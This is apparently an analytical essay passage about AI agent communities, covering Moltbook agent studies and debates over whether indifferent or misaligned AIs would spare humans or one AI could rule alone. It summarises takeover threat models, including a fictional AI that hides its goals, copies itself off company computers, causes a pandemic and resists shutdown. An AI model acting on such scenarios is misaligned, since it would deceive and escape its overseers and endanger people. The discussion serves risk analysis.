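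In aggregate, however, the site resembles a human forum. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts attract enormous discussions while most attract almost none, as on Reddit. Comments also tail off as they do on Twitter, with a ten-hour-old post receiving them at about a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post. But a discussion with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit.

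De Marzo and colleagues attribute the similarities to agents following majorities and gathering around popular content. That would be influence, but they measured the population as a whole, which cannot show whether one agent influenced another. A feed that puts new and popular posts at the top would produce similar patterns even if its readers had no interest in one another.

The software may also explain the lack of relationships. Dube and colleagues inspected OpenClaw and found that an agent forgets what it has read in the feed unless it deliberately saves it to a file. An agent that cannot remember a conversation partner cannot seek it out again. Moltbook therefore provides little evidence of what agents with good memories would do.

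### How much people steered the posts

Li tried to separate the agents that people were steering from those running on their own. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals because of its heartbeat, while a person who steps in makes the intervals uneven. For each of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so a perfectly regular agent scores zero. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3%), those above 1 as human-influenced (54.8%), and the rest as ambiguous.

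Li then traced six themes that had made headlines back to the first agent to post about each. None of these agents was clearly autonomous. Cryptocurrency promotion, talk of consciousness and "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans, all began with agents that posted irregularly. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested agents share something they had helped their human with. After the security breach, the site went offline and every agent lost its login. When the site returned, the share of posts about consciousness had fallen from 10.2% to 4.0%, and the share of anti-human posts from 0.43% to 0.06%. Li infers that people had been keeping these themes going.

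The outage is weaker evidence than Li suggests. Every agent needed its owner to log it back in, so a theme could fade because certain owners lost interest, even if their agents had been writing the posts on their own. Li is also inconsistent about which agents came back first, saying in one place that it was those people were steering and in another that it was those running on their heartbeats.

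The timing method probably undercounts autonomous agents as well. An agent that wakes exactly every four hours and posts on a random half of those occasions scores 0.71, which Li would call ambiguous. The outage could also make a perfectly regular agent look human-influenced. Thirty gaps of four hours and one gap of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the outage, produce a score of about 1.3 unless the calculation excludes the outage.

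There is better evidence that people were responsible for particular episodes. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of MIRI traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed. Four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in Li's initial collection, almost all on a single day. When two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a script. People staged some of what made Moltbook famous, but it is still unclear how much of the ordinary traffic they steered.

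### Two instances of Claude, and a naming game

Before Moltbook existed, Anthropic tried a much simpler arrangement, connecting two instances of Claude and giving them open-ended prompts, such as telling them they had complete freedom. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), a report on the models' behaviour, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence in 90 to 100% of these conversations. They then thanked and praised each other at length. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages.

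Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the models to behave this way. The pattern also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of test conversations in which the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

No owner or audience steered these conversations, which makes them better evidence that agents turn inward than anything on Moltbook. But two instances with no task and no news from outside have little to discuss except themselves. Each reply also becomes the other instance's input, so a slight leaning can grow. If a theme became 10% more prominent with each message, it would be about 17 times as prominent after 30 messages. Two copies of the same model have the same leanings, so neither is likely to change the subject.

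Some of the talk about consciousness on Moltbook may have the same origin. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of agents named their model in their profile, but 89% of those named Claude.

Another experiment shows that language models can influence each other strongly when they have a reason to. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of at least two dozen agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from the same list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know it belonged to a larger group. Even so, the whole group came to use one name. Groups also favoured certain names even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start, so the bias arose from their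 interaction.

Agents in the naming game had a memory of earlier encounters and a reward for agreeing, both of which Moltbook's agents mostly lacked. Agents can also copy each other without lasting memory if they can see the material. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, found that OpenAI agents sharing test answers on public wikis copied names and wording roughly in proportion to how often they appeared on the pages in view. These cases show that the indifference of Moltbook's agents to one another is not a fixed trait of language models, though neither shows that agents care about their group.

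### Prompting, imitation or lasting interests?

Agents may talk about themselves because people prompted them to, because they are imitating human forums and fiction about AI, or because they have a lasting interest in their own condition.

If prompting is the cause, the agents' talk should change when their instructions change. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this with archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files. A limit on new agents cut their first-day activity by 88%, and a ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community cut such posts there by 83%. When Moltbook rewrote the heartbeat checklist around 1 March, the number of posts fell by almost half. Advice to stay on topic or upvote good posts had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist.

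None of these changes was about self-discussion, but Dube and colleagues found a likely source for it in OpenClaw's standard files. The identity file includes the line "You're becoming someone" and a description of the agent as waking up fresh each session with only its files for memory. In the agent they examined, instructions and other fixed material took up about 25,300 tokens before it read any posts, while a typical post added about 200. Such instructions influence every message without making an agent's timing irregular, so Li's method would not detect them.

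Prompting cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's two instances came to discuss consciousness without being told in a file that they were becoming someone. Also, only 2.46% of the posts Li examined matched Moltbook's suggested topics.

Imitation would explain why agents produce such talk without being asked. Models learn from human writing about death, memory and intelligent machines, and a prompt about waking without memories makes similar writing more likely. Dube and colleagues give this explanation for the anxious tone of many posts. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) similarly cites evidence that agents drift from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data.

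The agents rarely quarrel, which suggests that they are not simply imitating Reddit. Zerhoudi and colleagues classified only 0.01% of the relations between posts and comments as conflicts. In the data of De Marzo and colleagues, downvotes make up 0.31% of votes, compared with 10 to 20% on human platforms. Developers train chatbots to be agreeable, and the standard instructions told agents to upvote generously. The agents seem to have taken their subjects from human writing but learned to be agreeable when they were trained as assistants.

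An agent with a lasting interest should keep it when its instructions change, return to the same subjects or partners, and give something up to pursue it. There is little sign of this on Moltbook. Few agents returned to their own discussions, and the interests they declared in their profiles hardly predicted what they wrote. Feng and colleagues compared each post with its author's profile and counted a match only if the two were more alike than 95% of random pairings. They found that 5.83% of posts matched, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

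Li and colleagues found that agents kept to their own subjects whatever others did. A lasting interest could explain this, but so could receiving the same identity file at every heartbeat. Agents' descriptions of themselves are ambiguous in the same way. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), one agent explains that it uses Moltbook for things it "can't put in a tourism post about a noodle shop". That could express a private interest, but a model could also write it from its instructions alone.

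The Moltbook data suggest that what agents posted came from a combination of standing instructions and imitation, and that people staged some of the most famous episodes. Claude's conversations with itself are the best evidence for something more durable, because the same themes returned in nearly every conversation and sometimes displaced an assigned task. These conversations show a strong tendency in one family of models. Before calling it an interest, one would want to see Claude return to those themes when it had something else to talk about and a reason to talk about it.

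## Would an AI community that ignores humans leave them safe?

An AI community that took no interest in people could harm them in two ways. It could use up the energy, land and materials they live on, without any ill will toward them. It could also take over the work through which people earn a living and keep some influence over their governments, even if every AI in it did what its owner asked. People might live safely among indifferent AIs, but the best arguments for this all depend on something besides indifference, such as a slight concern for people or a legal system that protects them.

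### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even an AI built only to win at chess would have a reason to acquire more computers, because they would let it search more moves. Bostrom argued more generally in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that agents with very different final goals would converge on the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring energy and matter, which are useful for nearly everything.

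The reasoning is short enough to write down. Let A(R) be the set of plans an agent can carry out with resources R. Extra resources never remove a plan, since the agent can leave them unused, so a larger amount R′ gives a set A(R′) that includes everything in A(R). Whatever the agent's goal, if U measures how well a plan serves it, then

max U over A(R′) ≥ max U over A(R)

This argument leaves out the effort and risk of getting the resources, which might outweigh their value. It also allows for extra resources adding no value at all, since an AI that has to organise one poetry reading gains nothing from a second power station. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replied that an AI with a modest goal can still find uses for more resources. An AI asked for exactly a million paperclips can always count them again, because it is never completely certain of the total. But a designer could presumably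 tell it to stop counting at 99.9% certainty.

Even if modest AIs are possible, a community might also include AIs that aren't modest. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt similarly argues that if some AIs want rapid industrial growth and others don't, the growth happens anyway unless the others fight it or everyone agrees to hold back. People's safety would therefore depend on how well the community restrained its most acquisitive members.

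### How cheap it would be to spare the Earth

At the Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its own radius. Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Some people who want faster AI development infer that superintelligent AIs would leave the Earth alone, because they could have practically all of the Sun's energy without it. Even if AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson sphere, leaving a gap for the Earth would cost them very little.

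Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic and rejects the inference. The same fraction of the $170 billion owned by the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault is $77, and Arnault does not hand $77 to everyone who could use it. A cheap gift still needs a motive. Yudkowsky adds that with a motive, the size of the Sun would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people run on 800 gigawatts, which is about five-millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. (Growing their food takes far more, since crops capture only a small part of the light that falls on them.)

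Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gives two further reasons for worry in *But why would the AI kill us?*. The first is that an indifferent AI could use both the Sun and life on Earth for energy, as long as burning plants and animals yielded more energy than collecting them used. The second is that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a serious rival to the first, so even an AI that didn't care about people at all would have a reason to stop them.

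### Would a little care be enough?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered Soares by estimating what the AIs would lose by sparing people. He thought that keeping the Earth habitable would delay their expansion by closer to a month than a year. Any delay would permanently lose them some resources, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, but Christiano put the loss at between a billionth and a trillionth of all the resources they could ever obtain. Guarding against a second superintelligence would take a similarly small share of a powerful civilisation's resources.

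Keeping people alive would take so little of the AIs' resources that even a very slight preference for doing so would be enough. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend much more than that on protecting animals they never see and on respecting gods they don't believe in. Christiano saw no reason to be confident that AIs would care less than this about the civilisation that made them.

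Soares agreed that an AI might well care a little about something resembling humans, but he doubted that this would save actual humans. People who want to preserve nature might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and so might change nature until little of the original was left. Similarly, an AI with a slight fondness for people could replace them with a version it preferred. He thought that making an AI care even slightly about people in the right way was almost as hard as aligning it completely.

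Greenblatt has put numbers on this disagreement, though he calls the subject very speculative. Assuming that misaligned AIs have taken over, he guesses there is an 85% chance that they have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either their own or one that other powerful beings give them through trade, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. People would then have about a 70% chance of being spared for this reason. After allowing for AIs that care a good deal and AIs that don't want to expand, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity at about 25%. One reader who accepted most of his reasoning put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15%.

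One of Greenblatt's reasons why slight care might fail is especially important for AI communities. If several AIs are racing to expand and cannot agree to slow down, an AI that spares people could lose a large share of what it stands to gain. Suppose two rival industries both double in size every month. If one waits a month to protect the Earth, it ends up half the size of the other, even though all AIs together would lose less than a billionth of what they stand to gain from the same delay. Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, for much the same reason. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI would soon win.

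The argument from slight care is therefore strongest for an AI that already rules alone and has no rival to fear. It is weakest for a community of competitors, unless they can make agreements that all of them keep.

### Would the competition for land be temporary?

The chemist Ugo Bardi expects AIs and people to separate before the competition gets that far. *The Limits to AIs*, an essay he wrote with Claude, starts from a 1934 experiment by the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause, who put two species of the single-celled *Paramecium* in one flask with one food supply. One species died out. Bardi thinks AIs would beat people in a similar contest for land, which AIs would want for solar panels and people for crops. But trees and grass also compete for light, and grass survives above the treeline, where trees cannot grow.

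Bardi's treeline for AIs is based on where solar panels work well. On Earth, they work best in deserts, where few people live, and badly in rainforests, monsoon regions and the far north. He estimates that 30 to 40% of ice-free land suits people reasonably well but is poor for panels. Panels work better still in orbit, where they receive 1,360 watts per square metre day and night, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. So he expects most AIs to move to orbit and leave much of the Earth's surface to humans.

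Even this hopeful forecast is not very comfortable for humans. The AIs would first mine whatever ores people had left, and a smaller human population would live by farming and by recycling the ruins of its former cities. Bardi's reason for thinking that AIs would stop at the treeline also conflicts with his reason for thinking that they would leave. He argues that they would not cover cloudy land with solar panels because they would use scarce minerals where the sunlight is best. But he also expects them to find vast supplies on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, and with enough minerals they could cover the cloudy land too. Cold regions would also attract AIs because data centres need cooling.

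A larger difficulty is that humans and AIs on opposite sides of the treeline would still share the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the matter within four light-years of the Earth, and that the next star is 4.25 light-years away. AIs that left for space would therefore gather around the Sun, whose light the Earth's plants need. If their industry started by using as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun and doubled its use every year, it would need the Sun's entire output after 31 years. At 3% annual growth, closer to the pace of the human economy, this would take about 730 years.

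### How well the comparison with ants holds up

Ants have done well in a world run by people, which supports Schmidhuber's reassuring comparison. But builders destroy ant nests every day without counting them, and the survival of ants in general does not protect a nest in the path of a new road.

Ants also survive for reasons that do not apply to people. They are tiny, breed fast and can live in cracks in the pavement. People are large animals that need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures, and most now also need working power grids and supply chains. Horses are a closer comparison, because they are large animals that stopped being useful. People had nothing against horses, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960 as cars, trucks and tractors replaced them. Soares notes that many of the remaining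 horses are there because some people like having them around.

Ants cannot build a rival to humanity, so people have little reason to watch them. But humans might be able to build a rival to an AI community, so the AIs would be unwise to ignore them completely.

Unlike ants, which did not make humans, people are making AIs and can try to influence what they care about. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants had been able to do the same with humans. In one of his stories, the humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them beside the nests to have more to kill. The ants cannot understand what an anteater farm is. Conitzer's subject is the difficulty of instructing a mind far beyond one's own, but the story also supports Soares's doubt about slight care, because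 these humans care about ants a great deal and their care gets some of the ants eaten.

### Displacement without intent

People could also lose influence without any AI taking anything from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well largely because they need people to function. If AIs replace people, that need disappears. This could happen even if every AI followed its instructions and had no concerns of its own.

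The economy comes first. Consumer spending is around 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Firms pay people, people buy what they want, and firms make what people buy. AI could break this circle in several steps:

- Firms hand tasks to AIs, and later decisions about investment and suppliers, because rivals that do so are faster and cheaper.
- AIs spread quickly, since a firm can copy a trained AI at once and owes it no minimum wage.
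- People stop training for jobs that they expect to vanish, which makes them easier to replace.
- As wages fall, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what they want.

Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AIs can do everything, probably because the remaining human tasks become more valuable while they still limit production. This timing makes a political response harder, because people would have the most power to protect themselves when they had the least reason to complain.

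Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot meet basic needs. The first can turn into the second. Suppose people and AIs begin with equal incomes, and human income then grows by 3% a year while AI income grows by 20%. After 30 years, human income is 2.4 times its starting level but only about 1% of all income. If land prices have risen in step with total income, which is now 120 times as large, people can afford only about 2% as much land as at the start. Because food production needs land, food could become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

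*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same sequence, in which widespread use of AI eliminates jobs and leaves people unable to afford to live. It classifies the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents. Much of the protection would therefore have to come after AIs were in use, by managing how society adopts them and making sure people's needs are met.

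Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has always needed people to spread it. An ideology that ruined its followers eventually lost them, which limited the harm it could do. If AIs come to write, pass on and consume much of culture, ideas could spread without being good for people or even tolerable to them. Their example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spreads partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

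States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to educate their subjects and extend their rights. It also meant that soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxed AI firms and relied on AI police would have less reason to invest in its people and could prevent most revolts. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens, though the comparison is only partial. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong, but it still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in its army.

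Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a healthy state to repair a failing economy, for instance by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income, would only move the problem. People would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. The firms that profited most from replacing people could also use the money to influence elections and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

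A critic could say that if every AI really did what its user wanted, people could ask their AIs to warn them and help them organise. This is a good objection to the idea that nobody would notice, but a weaker one to the argument from competition, because a firm that understands the danger still loses customers if it keeps its human managers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another weakness in gradual scenarios of this kind, which is that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A country with collapsing wages and a discontented population might not keep building chip factories and data centres as smoothly. The assumption is most plausible if AIs can already run the factories themselves.

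### Firms that trade with one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how AIs might reach that point, in a story about what he calls the "production web". Companies buy software that takes over the work of managers. The most automated firms make deals fastest, so they increasingly prefer to deal with one another. Automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing begin to supply everything the others need, until the group can operate without outside companies. Regulators can no longer follow what the firms are doing, but few people want to stop them because share prices are rising and goods are cheap. By the time it is clear that the firms are using up things people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, their facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to everyday life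 to shut down.

An economy can grow without ever selling anything to people. A mining firm can sell metal to a robot maker and buy robots from it, and both can use their profits to expand. In a model of growth by the mathematician John von Neumann, workers consume only what they need to keep working, and everything else goes into more production. If robots replace the workers, the goods that the workers consumed drop out of the model and growth continues.

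These firms resemble the AI communities that Schmidhuber expects, since they deal mostly with one another, but they came to do so by competing for ordinary business. The weak point in Critch's story is ownership. Each firm starts with human shareholders, who could demand dividends or vote to protect the water supply. For the story to end as it does, the shareholders must lose control of their firms, or the firms that obey them must lose out to firms that put everything into growth. The second seems quite possible without strong laws, since a firm that pays no dividends can expand faster. But if the laws hold and people keep their shares, they could live on the firms' profits even if the firms don't otherwise need people.

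### Whether trade would protect people

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein think that trade could also keep the peace between people and misaligned AIs. Without it, they argue, both sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by attacking no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace. People want to switch off an AI that pursues the wrong goals. The AI expects this and prepares to resist, which gives people a reason to act sooner. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects to be switched off. Promising not to switch it off would not help much either, because the AI would have no reason to believe the promise.

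They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. Neither side could enforce a single peace treaty, because the betrayed side might not survive to sue. But courts could enforce thousands of small bargains, such as trading computing time for medical research. Each bargain would leave both sides slightly better off, and an attack would end all future bargains.

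This peace depends on whether an AI gains more from trading with people than from attacking them. Suppose an AI could gain 20 units by attacking, while trade with people brings it 2 units a year. If it values next year's gains 5% less than this year's, all its future trade is worth about 2 / 0.05 = 40 units, and it keeps the peace. If people's services become worth only half a unit a year, the total falls to 10 and the AI does better by attacking, even though the legal rights haven't changed. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that human labour could become worthless, but reply that people may remain better than AIs at some valuable activities for much longer than many expect.

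The law of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo described in 1817, implies that people and AIs could both gain from trade even if AIs were better at everything, when each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce. The table compares an AI and a person who can each spend a day either making designs or doing repairs.

| | Designs per day | Repairs per day | Designs given up for each repair |
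|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | ½ |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it could make ten designs in the time it takes to do one repair. Suppose the person does two repairs and the AI gives six designs in exchange for each. The person gets twelve designs for a day's work instead of one. The AI gives up twelve designs instead of the twenty it could have made in the time the repairs would have taken it. Both are better off, as Ricardo's law predicts.

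But the AI will never give more than 20 designs for the two repairs, because at that point it might as well do them itself. So a person can earn at most 20 designs a day. Now suppose that the land, water and power that keep a person alive for a day could instead help an AI produce 50 more designs. The owner of those resources can charge 50 designs for them, so the person can buy less than half of what they need. The person still gains from trade, but not enough to live on.

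Better AIs could make this worse. If AIs become ten times as productive at both jobs, an AI still gives up ten designs to do a repair, so the most a person can earn is still 20 designs. But the resources that keep the person alive could now yield 500 designs instead of 50. If the owner of a busy AI can also start another copy cheaply, the AI no longer gives up any designs to do a repair, and the wage falls to the cost of running the copy for a few minutes. Yudkowsky makes the same point about horses. Ricardo's reasoning depends on both traders continuing to exist, and it was not always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on.

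### Whether AIs would respect human property

People who cannot live on wages could still live on what they own, as pensioners do. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since at least 2009, in his blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, that the important thing is therefore to share a legal system with AIs, whatever the AIs want. He compares this to choosing a country to retire to, since a retired person has few skills to offer and mainly needs the locals to respect property. AIs with conflicting goals would need property law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law covered people, breaking it to rob them would endanger an arrangement every AI relied on.

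If this argument is right, indifferent AIs would have the motive that Yudkowsky says they lack. It depends on there being a community, since an AI that ruled alone would have nobody to keep the peace with. The argument is stronger if AIs expect newer models to overtake them, because they would then have their own reason to support a rule against taking property from owners who can no longer defend it.

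However, a legal system can protect some owners carefully and others hardly at all. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court held that Native American nations could not sell full title to their land to private buyers, only to the government. American settlers continued to respect each other's title deeds while their government took over most of the continent. AIs could similarly respect each other's property but not humans', and the line between the two groups would be easy to draw. People could also lose their property legally, by signing contracts they did not understand or by selling land piece by piece to AIs that could always offer more.

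Hanson's argument is more convincing if people and AIs share institutions from the beginning. At first people would own nearly everything AIs wanted, so AIs would have the most to gain from robbing them, but they would also be too weak to do without human courts, customers and power stations. Later, human property might be a tiny part of the economy, and if AIs rewrote the law to seize it, the resulting distrust among them might outweigh the property's value. The dangerous period would be in between, when AIs no longer needed people but people still owned a large share of what the AIs were competing for.

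## Could one AI pull far enough ahead to rule alone?

Hanson's hope that property law would protect people would fail if one AI ruled alone. To do so, an AI would have to start ahead of its rivals and turn its lead into control before they caught up. This would be much easier if the lead grew. The evidence so far suggests that leads are short and that AI does not yet speed up AI research enough to widen them, though its contribution to research is growing.

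### How a small lead could become total control

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used this idea to argue that one AI might end up in charge of everything. He writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

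rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the AI further. While people do the research, the effort grows slowly. Once the AI does most of it, every improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If the difficulty stays constant, the AI's intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises faster than the AI's ability, progress slows even though the AI is improving itself.

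Whether the leading project ends up alone depends on how quickly its AI improves and how far behind the next project is. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. A four-month lead would be enormous if an AI went from human level to far beyond it in a week, but would hardly matter if the same change took thirty years. If it took months or a few years, Bostrom thought the leader might end up alone or might still have rivals.

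He also had to explain why the United States did not take over the world between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. He answered that governments dislike gambling with what they already have, gain less and less from extra power, and need many people to go along with their plans. An AI might have none of these reasons to hold back, especially if all its copies wanted the same thing. It would also have the motive Soares describes for stopping anyone from building a second superintelligence.

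*Paths to singleton*, an essay that builds on Bostrom's book, adds an economic reason. Strong people usually trade with weaker people because conquest uses up a lot of resources and because the weaker side's most valuable asset is often its labour, much of which conquest would destroy. An AI that could fill captured computers with copies of itself would lose much less by conquest. The essay also assumes that a singleton never breaks up, because it can suppress every challenger. This assumption seems too strong, since copies that are far apart might come to disagree, for the reasons Takahashi gives, and a ruler can make mistakes.

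### A story of one escaped AI

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares present the danger as a story. A company called Galvanic leaves a new model, Sable, running overnight on a huge number of chips to work on unsolved math problems. Sable's training has given it goals nobody intended, and it works out that it could achieve more of them if it were free. It hides this, copies itself onto computers outside the company's control, gets money and finds people to work for it.

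Sable is at first wary of building a more intelligent successor, because it cannot be sure the successor would share its goals. Instead it causes a pandemic. The weakened survivors give it more and more computing power because it is their best source of treatments. Eventually it becomes superintelligent, and the remaining people die as it puts the Earth's resources to other uses.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events would follow this course. They compare the situation to a chess game against a far stronger player, where a spectator can predict the winner but not the moves.

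The story is less convincing as an argument that only one AI would win. Sable has to be well ahead of other AIs when it escapes, or at least lucky that none of them gets in its way. If a dozen companies had models as capable as Sable, some of those models might be guarding the computers Sable needs, and others might be trying to escape themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people would be no safer with several escaped AIs than with one. That may be true, but it doesn't settle how many AIs would rule.

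### What happens to a four-month lead

Suppose the capability of the best AI doubles every four months and a rival follows the same path four months behind. When the leader's capability has doubled seven times, the rival's has doubled six times. The leader therefore stays twice as capable as the rival for as long as this pattern continues.

Now suppose AI speeds up research so that each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The leader completes its seventh doubling after

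4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + 2.05 + 1.64 + 1.31 + 1.05 ≈ 15.8 months

By then the rival has been on the same path for 11.8 months, which is long enough for four doublings. It is three doublings behind, so the leader is 2³ = 8 times as capable. In general, if the leader has completed n doublings and the rival m, then

0.8ᵐ = 0.8ⁿ + 0.2

If progress gets harder, so that each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, the equation becomes 1.2ᵐ = 1.2ⁿ − 0.2 and the lead shrinks. The table shows the leader's advantage in each case.

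| Leader's doublings | Steady pace | Each doubling 20% shorter | Each doubling 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 2 times | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 2 times | 4.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 7 | 2 times | 8 times | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 2 times | 26 times | 1.1 times |

These figures are only illustrative, and the accelerating case cannot continue for long. It would fit infinitely many doublings into 20 months, and chips, electricity or something else would run short before then.

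In all three cases, the rival still reaches the leader's seventh doubling only four months later. The leader's growing advantage therefore gives it sole control only if it can stop the rival within those four months.

A lead in capability also doesn't translate into an equal lead in power. An AI that can complete tasks eight times as long as its rival can is not eight times as rich or persuasive, and it may still run on chips that somebody else can switch off. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, notes in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that more intelligent people are only somewhat more likely to gain political or military power. He thinks the link could be closer for AIs because their abilities are more even across subjects. A small advantage can also decide some contests. For example, an attacker may need to find only one flaw that the defenders have missed.

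### Does AI research already speed itself up?

The best available estimate comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI would keep improving faster and faster even without adding researchers or computing power. The paper tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls. Matching GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, took about 700 times less computing in 2026 than in 2019, so the amount needed halved about every nine months.

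The model contains two feedback loops. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. More efficient algorithms also produce more capable AIs, which help researchers find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

a + b × c > 1

where a is the effect of existing efficiency on new improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on new improvements, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. If a is 0.3, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, for example, the total is 0.7 and the rate of progress falls over time. If AIs became twice as useful in research, b would rise to 1.6, the total would be 1.1, and progress would speed up. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a has been well below 1, so help from AI would have to make up the difference.

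Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general AI ability. They calculate that the condition is met only if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would multiply by about 2.4 at 9% per point and by about 4 at 15%.

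The estimate is rough, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools are old, but similar mistakes could distort newer reports. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the benefit per point has been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

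According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and it can also be fast without being self-amplifying. The acceleration might not continue, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists energy, data, hardware, the pace of experiments and human decisions among the things that could limit it. For example, if AIs can do nine-tenths of the research but people must still choose the experiments, the research can go no faster than people make those choices.

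Even a lasting acceleration might not favour a single AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several research organisations and finds that, by sharing improvements, they can become self-amplifying as a group even when none of them would be alone. A company that cut itself off from the others to protect its lead could lose the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues add that AIs might improve rapidly at AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. Such an AI could be far ahead on research tests and still be bad at running a country.

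### How long leads have lasted

Leads among AI developers have usually lasted only months. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote for the better of two models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the ranking from the site's first months in 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in March 2024. Over the following year, OpenAI, Google and xAI each held first place. In January 2026, Millidge still described many laboratories as seemingly about equally advanced.

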